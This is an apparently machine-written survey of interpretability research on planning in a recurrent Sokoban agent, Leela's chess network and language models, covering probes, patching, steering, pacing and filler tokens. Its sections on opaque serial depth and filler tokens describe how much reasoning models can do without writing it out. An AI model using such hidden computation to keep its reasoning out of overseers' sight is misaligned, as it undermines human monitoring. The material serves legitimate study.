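# Planning in Recurrent Game Agents and in Language Models: How It Is Detected and Which Methods Carry Across

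## What planning means here, and how the three kinds of network compute

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action on the basis of the actions that could follow it. Programmers have long written planning into machines by hand. A classical chess engine, for example, contains the rules of the game, generates possible continuations, scores their final positions and plays the first move of the continuation that scores best. A neural network contains no such hand-written procedure. It turns input into output by computing intermediate numbers, called activations, using numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Researchers have nevertheless found signs of planning inside networks that nobody designed to plan. The best-studied cases are a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The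 evidence is more mixed for language models, which write text one piece at a time.

Good play is not enough to show that a network plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out that a chess network might attack two pieces at once with a knight simply because the geometry of the board resembles positions where that worked. Enough such rules of thumb could look like foresight. Whether a network plans, and where in the network the plan is, also depends on what planning means, and researchers in this field do not all define it the same way.

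### Plan, look-ahead, search and latent planning

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the Sokoban network and deliberately defined planning by its effects rather than by the network's internal workings. By their definition, an agent that plans should cope with a vast range of unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. Older definitions require a model of the environment and an explicit simulation of what would happen in it. Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked how those definitions would classify a network that had learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly.

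Something other than planning might produce the same effects, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They treat plans as sequences of possible future actions, and they say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to what planning means in classical AI and neuroscience. It differs from the usual definition in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only in not requiring an explicit world model, so the agent can predict consequences in any way.

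Evaluation is the hardest of these requirements to demonstrate, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) separates it from the rest. The paper defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can read the actions off the network's internal state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. In symbols, a ≈ m(z, s), where z is the network's current state, s is a later state of the game, a is the action the agent will take there and m is the simple model. This relation must still hold when an experimenter edits z. *Search* is the further claim that the network generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

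The separation matters because researchers agree that the Sokoban network represents a plan but disagree about whether it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that they found no search, while Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the second view. The bare sense of "plan", widened to cover future words as well as future actions, is the most useful starting point because it leaves open how a network arrived at the plan.

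In chess, the usual claim is weaker than search. Jenner and colleagues claim *look-ahead*, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since reported evidence that the network also considers alternative lines. That is a step towards search, and comparing the lines by their value would be a further step.

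With language models the planned items are tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a model reads and writes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the term *latent planning* for planning that stays in the activations, as opposed to reasoning that a model writes out. They set two conditions on an internal representation of a future word:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word, at least two tokens later.
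- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context into which the word fits.

Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which is naturally completed with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun, so a model that plans should already represent "accountant" when it outputs "an", and should output "an" partly because of that representation.

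Another of their examples, the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", shows how a network can meet one definition and fail another. If a model represents "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and deleting this representation stops it from naming Austin two tokens later, then a simple classifier could read the answer early and an edit could change it. When the definition is applied to words instead of moves, this is a causally represented plan one word long, and it satisfies the forward condition. It very probably fails the backward condition, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model didn't choose that word to lead to "Austin". Predictability alone is even weaker evidence of planning, since the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable even though the model doesn't need a plan.

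*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes planning from *improvisation*. Its example is a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model can end the second line with "rabbit" or "habit". An improvising model writes word by word and picks a rhyme only at the last position, while a planning model settles on "rabbit" first and chooses the earlier words to lead to it. Both processes can produce the same line, so the text alone can't show which one the model used. The paper's test therefore examines features, which are directions in the model's activations isolated by a helper network. Each feature tends to represent one concept. A feature counts as planning if it encodes the future word, called the target, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one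 token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the text. The test gives no verdict when the target already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to that earlier occurrence.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish two grades of evidence for planning. A position in the text has a *planning-compatible representation* if a classifier can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. The position is a *causally active planning site* only if replacing its activations with those from a different rhyme redirects what the model writes.

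The definitions of planning for language models are stricter than the game definitions about intermediate steps, but less strict about evaluation. They are stricter about steps because the intermediate words in a sentence might have appeared without a plan. In Sokoban, a box has to pass through the squares on the way to its target, so the intermediate moves are automatically part of the plan. None of the language-model definitions quoted above requires a model to compare candidate words, so a model could satisfy all of them without searching.

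### Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The levels in these studies come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez and colleagues generated. Each level has four boxes and four targets in a playable area of eight by eight squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and stepping onto a box's square pushes the box one square further. If a wall or another box blocks the way, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

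That last rule makes some mistakes permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner holds no target, the level is lost. Other traps are harder to see. In one set of levels that Bush and colleagues built, a box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target looks like progress but blocks the corridor. The agent gets 1 point for placing a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it, gets 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step, so this push brings an immediate reward. In general, the game is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

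### The recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Guez and colleagues called their design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it holds a state, a store of numbers that it updates at every step and carries forward to the next. In a ConvLSTM the state has the shape of a grid, and the update at each square draws on the three-by-three patch around it, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. The version that most researchers study, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times for every step of the game. Each run is a tick. Writing i(t) for the encoded picture of the board at step t, f for the stack of layers and s(t, n) for the state after tick n, the computation is

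s(t, 0) = s(t − 1, 3), and s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n − 1)) for n = 1, 2, 3.

The function f is the same each time. The network passes through nine layers in sequence before each move, and its state carries over, so it can use that computation for the next move too. An experimenter can also give the agent a few thinking steps, in which it computes but does not act.

Each layer's state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid the size of the board, so every square has 32 numbers in each layer. The grid is 8×8 in Bush and colleagues' agent, which receives the board as symbols, and 10×10 in Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, which receives a small colour image that includes the surrounding wall. Two extra connections spread information faster than the three-by-three patches could. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and each layer receives a board-wide average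 and maximum of its own earlier output. At the end, fully connected layers turn the grid into a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

Both groups trained their agents by model-free reinforcement learning, using an actor-critic method, so the agents had no simulator or search routine. After an action, training changes the weights in proportion to (g − v) ∇log π, where g is the reward that followed, v is the network's estimate of that reward and π is the probability the network gave to the action. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million game steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels at the ordinary difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs, a network of 1.29 million parameters, for about two billion steps and reached 99.3%. Neither procedure directly rewards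 planning. Because the two agents were trained separately, a detail found in one may not hold in the other.

### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines of play from the current position. A neural network guides the search. Its policy output suggests which moves to explore, and its value output predicts the result of the game from each position reached. The engine then plays the move it has explored most often. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the policy network alone, which processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

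Leela's network is a transformer, which treats its input as a series of positions, each with its own list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and another then processes each position separately. Leela's network assigns one position to each of the board's 64 squares. Attention runs in both directions, so information can move from any square to any other. The network has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads (parallel attention operations with separate weights), and 109 million parameters in total.

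To produce its output, the network scores every pair of source and target squares, using only the final numbers at those two squares. It then removes the illegal moves from the resulting 64-by-64 table. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes the design as it has developed in Leela, argues that matching tokens to squares suits the geometry of chess. It also argues that this makes attention patterns and activations directly attributable to squares, and this second advantage is the important one for finding a plan.

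The version under study learned from games that an earlier Leela had played with search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the training targets. The policy output learns to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the value output learns to predict the final result. Training thus pushed the network to produce in one pass what a long search had produced, which makes it close to the imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined. But the network could reach these targets either by looking ahead or by using a very large stock of pattern rules, so we can't tell from its training which it does.

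### Decoder-only language models

The usual kind of language model, called decoder-only, is also a transformer. Its positions hold the tokens of a text in order, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. At the last position, the network outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers train the model to predict the next token of existing text, then usually train it further to follow instructions. The planning studies mainly cover the open model families Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

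In a language model, attention reads only from the current and earlier positions, so later positions can read a position's activations but not change them. If a model has chosen a rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet, the rhyme has to be stored at a position already processed, perhaps the line break, and the model has to retrieve it from there when it is needed. The Sokoban network can overwrite its plan in place at every tick, but a language model has to make any change of plan at a new position.

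The sampled word is a second kind of memory, because it is added to the text that every later forward pass (one run through all the layers) takes as input. In written reasoning, the model uses this memory by writing an intermediate step and then continuing from it. A single forward pass has no such loop, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence.

### Four properties that affect detection

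If a network reuses its weights over time, an experimenter can give it extra computation and watch what changes. If the network also has board alignment, meaning its internal layout has one position per square, the experimenter knows where to look for a plan. A fixed set of moves provides the labels for a classifier, and when the best answer is known, the experimenter can check the decoded plan against it.

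| | DRC(3,3) | Leela's policy network | Decoder-only language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights reused over time | Yes: three ticks per step, with a state carried between steps | No: one forward pass per position | Between tokens, through the text and stored activations; not within a forward pass |
| Board-aligned | Yes | Yes | No: positions follow the order of the text |
| Fixed set of possible moves | Yes: four directions | Yes: pairs of squares | A fixed vocabulary, but many wordings for one idea |
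| Known best answer | Yes: a solver can find a shortest solution | Yes, in puzzles: the principal variation | Seldom: several rhymes or phrasings may serve |

The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position. The Lichess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used include it. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the best line to represent it.

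### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues let their agent play levels to the end, noted the direction in which it next pushed a box off each square, and trained probes to predict this from earlier activations. Their smallest probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers for one square for each of five answers (four directions and "never"), which takes 160 weights. A probe that small can hardly work out a solution by itself. As a further check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights, and see how much worse it does.

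Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present. Ma and Rui describe how it could be present but unused. If the line break in a couplet attends strongly to the rhyme word before it, the activations at the line break will contain the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information stored at a given place. The experimenter runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some important detail, then repeats the clean run with the activations at that place replaced by those from the corrupted run. If the output changes, it depended on something stored there. The choice of corruption matters a great deal. Jenner and colleagues altered a single square or piece position and, to exclude differences that a shallow rule would pick up, kept only the changes that strongly affected Leela's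 choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's.

They measured the effect in *log odds*, which for a probability p is

log(p / (1 − p)),

with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero. A fall of 1.88 multiplies the odds by about 0.15, and so takes 50% down to about 13%. The same fall takes 90% down to about 58%. The scale lets researchers average over positions where the network was nearly certain and positions where it was not, but a given fall can mean quite different losses of probability.

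*Ablation* means removing a component, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measuring the resulting loss in performance. The component can be very small. Jenner and colleagues, for example, zeroed single entries in an attention pattern, each of which controls the flow of information from one square to another. Because zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal operation, some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the component. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing the result with ablations of similar components.

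*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations in order to change what the network represents and does. A trained probe supplies a natural choice of vector. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for, say, "up" to the numbers at one square. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that would lift the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

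where h is the activations and p is the probe's weights. If α is too low nothing happens, and if it is too high the agent moves at random. In language models Nainani and colleagues steer in the negative direction, subtracting the feature for a future word and letting the model write on.

Of the four methods, steering allows the most specific prediction. Removing a plan should spoil the behaviour, but many other kinds of damage might do the same. If a different plan is written in, the agent should carry out that plan, which is much less likely to happen by accident. For the same reason, Nainani and colleagues do not call it planning when the steered text turns to nonsense, even if the target word has disappeared.

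## Behavioural tests: what extra computing time changes

Under Guez and colleagues' definition, an agent that plans should do better when it has more time to compute. Anyone can test this without looking inside the network, by adding thinking steps and counting how many more levels the agent solves.

### The original result

Guez and colleagues forced their trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Across five networks tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the extra steps improved performance by about 5%. A plain LSTM, whose state is a flat list of numbers instead of a grid, did not improve, so recurrence alone does not produce the effect.

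The medium set contains newly generated levels that a small DRC, with one layer, one tick and its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. Extra computation has the most room to help on these levels because that network uses very little. The hard set contains levels that a DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts.

The agent also met the other two parts of the definition. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating the future solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for the small DRC. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower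 for the small DRC. These results make it very unlikely that the agent had memorised solutions. They don't rule out that it had learned good general rules, which would also work on new layouts and with extra boxes.

### Thinking steps and the first box

In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the original figure. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain was larger on harder levels, and the levels that the agent solved only after more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions. However, the number of thinking steps a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined in solving it. The two should correlate if the network searches the way A* does.

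Much of the gain comes from not pushing the first box too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. Without the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, and often made the rest of the puzzle impossible. With the extra time, it placed the first three boxes much later and the fourth at about the same time as before. Across all levels, however, the extra steps barely changed when the agent placed the first three boxes, according to *Pacing outside the box*, a summary of the same project from the research organisation FAR AI.

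The early push may still be a sensible habit on average. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in this version of the game, so an agent can earn a higher total reward by solving slightly fewer levels in fewer steps.

### Pacing

Without forced thinking steps, the agent sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started, touching no box, before working on the puzzle. The loop leaves the board unchanged, and each step incurs a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and they argue that training favoured it because it gives the network more ticks before a move that it cannot undo. Alternatively, the loops may be accidents that training never removed.

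The timing of these cycles fits the first explanation. After merging overlapping cycles, the researchers counted 13,702 on medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, when the plan is least complete and a wrong push can do the most damage.

The researchers then compared the agent's internal plan at the start of a cycle with its plan at other moments. They used a probe to read the planned box movements from the network's state and scored it with F1, which falls when the probe predicts pushes that never happen or misses pushes that do. Plans are worse early in a level whether or not the agent is pacing, so the researchers matched each cycle step with a non-cycle step at the same point in another episode. On hard levels, the score was 51% where cycles began and 68% at the matched steps. During cycles, the score then rose by 0.96 points per step and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step,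 compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares outside them.

So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves while it paces. The faster improvement is less convincing evidence than the low starting score, since a poor plan has more room to improve. The two distributions also overlap, which suggests that some cycles are accidental. In one toy level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, walked back and went left. This also counts as a cycle under the definition used here, although it looks more like a change of plan than a pause.

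Experiments that replace the walking with standing still are stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level, during which it stood still, removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In a second experiment, when the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps, the researchers gave it N thinking steps instead. *Pacing outside the box* reports that 82% of the cycles disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on ordinary levels. If the walking itself had been useful, standing still should not have replaced it so well.

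Finally, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents for 800 million steps with an explicit "do nothing" action. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for doing nothing was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the agent. The lower the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents chose it, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed roughly constant. This count excludes cycles after the last box placement, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable walks in circles until time runs out. The agents seem to have learned to delay by a certain amount, using whichever form of delay had the lowest penalty.

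### When the benefit appears during training

Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent's internal plans and its benefit from thinking time develop together during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could decode its future moves and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps, which give the network 15 extra ticks. The two measures correlated strongly, and the agent began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

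That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because most of an agent's abilities improve early in training. A more specific finding is that the agent began to benefit from extra computation at about the point in training when it became able to use that computation to improve its decoded plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agent for much longer. Most of the benefit, measured as the difference between eight thinking steps and none, appeared within 70 million training steps, and the benefit grew slightly until 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, even as the agent kept improving at the game. They speculate that the agent had learned when to stop and think on medium puzzles, so it needed less forced thinking. If they are right, the size of the benefit is a poor measure of how much an agent plans, because a better planner may gain less.

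### Larger boards

Researchers often take success on problems larger than any in training as a sign that a network has learned a procedure and not just a collection of cases. The DRC's convolutional core can run on a larger board because it applies the same weights at every square, but the complete network cannot, because its final layers take a fixed number of inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers with probes that read the next move at each square, and combined the readings into one decision. This substitute reproduced the agent's moves on medium levels with 77.9% accuracy.

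On a public collection of Sokoban levels, the adapted network solved 64 of the 484 levels longer than ten squares in both directions (13%) and 38 of the 203 longer in only one (19%). The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. It also solved only 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the original size (45%), so board size cannot explain all the failures. The levels were also harder than those in training, and the substitute output lost information. Two to four thinking steps helped on most sets of levels, and one large level needed 128.

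A simpler test used square levels in which the agent has to take boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but contains no real puzzle. The network solved every such level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the way. An ordinary path-finding program would only have needed more time. What the network learned extends beyond its training boards, but extra computation doesn't remove its limit on route length.

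### How much computation can happen in sequence

A thinking step is useful because each new operation can build on the result of the last. To compare the Sokoban test with tests on other networks, we have to count how many operations each network can perform in sequence.

DRC(3,3) performs nine layer applications before every move. Five thinking steps add 45 more, so its first real move comes after 54. The chain grows with each step, reaching 270 layers by the thirtieth move of a game without thinking steps. Guez and colleagues found that DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers and a single tick, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) on medium levels but ended slightly ahead, at 94% against 91.5%. Reusing the same weights within a step is therefore not essential for good play. Leela's policy network stops after its 15 layers, so experimenters cannot give it more time.

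The corresponding figure for a language model is the number of layers it applies to each token. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the two large open models that Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined in *Reading Between the Dots*, have about 60 layers each. That is slightly more than the DRC's 54, but the counts are not directly comparable because one transformer layer does far more than one layer of the DRC.

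Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a better unit. They break a network's computation into basic operations on at most two numbers each, then count the operations in the longest chain between two points that a person could read, such as two tokens of text. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Adding eight numbers, for example, counts as three operations, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. They calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest.

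For a network with L layers, activations of width D and an input of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

- L (log T + log D) in a transformer
- (L + T) log D in a recurrent network.

Each further step lengthens the chain in the recurrent network, but a longer input barely lengthens it in a transformer, because T appears only inside a logarithm.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, circuits of low depth cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. The theorem concerns problems that grow without limit, so it does not rule out a model choosing a rhyme in advance or looking a few moves ahead.

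Language models have not become much deeper in recent years. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the width of the activations, S is the length of the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only four operations per layer. Among open models that reason in writing, they found none deeper than 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who stated that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly added serial computation by letting models write more before they answer, although looped models, which rerun some of their layers before each token, could change that.

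### Language models that may not write

A thinking step gives a recurrent agent more serial computation without producing text, and a standard language model has no exact equivalent. If the model is allowed to write before answering, the experiment also measures what the text contributes. Researchers can instead measure what the model solves in a single pass, and they can add meaningless tokens before the answer to see whether these help.

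Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) did both with 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer immediately. The tasks were a calculation with five to seven nested operations and the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 stood between each question and its answer. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models in per cent.

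| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

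The asterisks mark models whose interfaces do not let a researcher write the beginning of the model's answer. Their scored attempts may not be a fair sample, so the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 warrants particular caution.

The columns without filler show that a model can work out a lot without writing down its steps. GPT-5.5 got almost every nested calculation right, while GPT-5.2 got fewer than a quarter right. The results also depend heavily on the task, so no single score captures how much a model can do this way. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied almost perfectly but failed at more than 80% of the nested calculations. Newer models, including Astra, may well do better than any in the table.

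### Filler tokens

The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the answer. But the model runs each filler token through all its layers, and later positions can read the results, so filler adds computation. This computation is parallel, whereas a thinking step in the DRC adds serial computation. Each layer can use only what lower layers have produced, so the chain of computation from question to answer is limited to one pass through the layers, however many filler tokens come between them. Adding filler is the nearest available counterpart to the Sokoban test, but a negative result would provide little evidence about planning, and a positive one would not show that the model had thought for longer.

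Brauer and colleagues recount that commercial models in 2023 gained nothing from filler, and that small transformers learned to use it only with special training. Some newer models benefit without such training. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score by 10 to 11 points on both tasks but helped DeepSeek V3.2 only with multiplication. The kind of filler also matters. The fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained no solved examples helped it most when the prompt contained five or ten.

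Brauer and colleagues used questions with known intermediate values, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, or a chain of small equations. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on sums that required recalling one fact, and from 31% to 61% on the equations. Kimi K2 rose from 18% to 36% on the equations. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, rose from 31% to 46% with its written reasoning switched off. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the model uses the filler to work on the question.

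They also found that, on the equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order as in a single pass without filler, from lower layers to higher ones. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus seems to spread the ordinary single-pass computation over more positions, as expected from the argument about depth. To test whether the answer depended on the filler activations, the researchers replaced them with those from a similar problem that had a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 35% of 409 pairs, which shows that the model used these activations. It became the other problem's answer in only 6% of pairs, so the swap disrupted the calculation more often than it redirected it.

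A higher score with filler is not enough to establish hidden computation. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, and filler still improved Qwen3-235B's score on multiplication without solved examples. Those positions could not have held any work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

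None of these tasks requires planning either. The answer to each is a fact, a letter or a number, not a sequence of moves or words that has to reach a particular end. A test closer to the Sokoban experiment would put filler before the first move of a puzzle, or between the two lines of a couplet, and count how often the model succeeds. Neither study includes such a test.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

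Extra ticks could help the Sokoban network even if it represented no future moves. Each convolution carries detailed information about a square only one square further, so with more ticks the network could work out more about the present board, such as which areas the player can reach or where a box would get stuck. Its rules of thumb would then be more reliable, and it would make fewer fatal pushes. A reader of *Pacing outside the box* raised this objection, asking whether the extra time might simply let the network extract more complex features, as a deeper feedforward network would.

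The pacing experiments alone don't answer this objection, because they show that the agent delays when some useful computation is unfinished, but not that the computation is a plan. The comparison of plan quality is relevant, but only because the researchers used a probe to look inside the network.

The test can also miss a plan that is there. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feedforward network to play Sokoban. It carries no memory from one step to the next, so neither thinking steps nor pacing can help it. Yet a probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, nearly as high as for the DRC. Leela's policy network cannot use extra time either, so evidence that it looks ahead has to come from its activations.

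## Decoding future moves and future words from activations

If a probe can predict a network's later behaviour from its earlier activations, the network may already have worked out what it will do, or its behaviour may be easy to guess from the input. To help tell these apart, researchers compare the probe's score with a baseline, which is the score of a similar probe without access to the network's computation.

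### One label per square in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each label is "never" if the event does not happen again in the game.

The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others. One type reads a single square and has 160 weights, while another reads the three-by-three patch around that square and has 1,440. The baseline probes read the same patches of the raw board instead of the network's state.

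Accuracy would be a misleading score here. More than nine squares in ten have the box label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right more than 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For each of the five answers, they combined precision P (the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct) with recall R (the share of its true cases that the probe finds):

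F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so each direction counts as much as "never". A probe that always answered "never" would score about 0.19. The table shows the averages for the network's second layer.

| Label | Probe reads | One square | Nine squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | Network's state | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agent's next approach | Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
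| Next box push | Network's state | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Next box push | Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because a single square of the raw board contains nothing about its surroundings. The nine-square baseline is fairer, but its score is still far below the score on the network's state. Adding the neighbouring squares roughly doubled the baseline's score but hardly changed the score on the network's state, and the pattern continued with five-by-five and seven-by-seven patches. The network has evidently gathered the information about a square's future at that square.

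A plan is a sequence of actions, so Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes read a whole layer at once and had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probe, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. A researcher who had tried only these labels would have found almost no plan. The agent's plan seems to resemble a map with arrows on it rather than a timed list of moves, and the arrows alone do not show which route the agent will take first.

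The arrows in the decoded maps usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, but some are wrong. Arrows for the agent's walking are wrong more often than arrows for boxes, especially where the agent walks without pushing anything. Most mistakes disappear later in the game. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent mainly plans the box routes and adds walking where it needs to.

### How far ahead the Sokoban plan reaches

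Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their agent. They used the hard levels and left out the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming. The input to their probes was 192 numbers per square, taken from all three layers. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the agent's directions, so box directions were again easier to decode.

The box probe also correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median solution to an ordinary level (30 steps). This figure is a share of the moves that did happen, so false arrows do not lower it, although they do lower the F1 score. Some of these predictions are also slightly easier than the 50-step gap suggests, because a box one square from its target may wait that long for a push that is easy to guess throughout. But the hard levels cannot be solved by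 making the obvious push each time, so easy pushes are unlikely to account for most of the 90%.

### The plan improves with each tick

Researchers can decode an agent's plan after every tick while it waits. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games and applied the one-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over this period for both labels in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same for box directions in their agent. The decoded plan was inaccurate at first, improved quickly, and grew longer as the agent waited.

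A small part of the rise could come from the probes. Bush and colleagues trained them on states recorded after the last tick of a step, so states from the first or second tick may differ from the training data. This difference cannot explain the improvement from the end of one step to the end of the next.

This improvement is connected to the agent's success in the corridor levels, where pushing the near box onto its target blocks the way to the far one. In the examples with 14-square corridors that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the agent failed without thinking steps and succeeded with five. After three ticks, the decoded plan still included the blocking push. Over the following ticks, the planned path extended backward from the far end of the corridor, and when it reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed. The agent needed more thinking steps for longer corridors. To solve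 at least half of the levels, it needed none for two-square corridors, two for ten-square corridors and three for 14-square ones.

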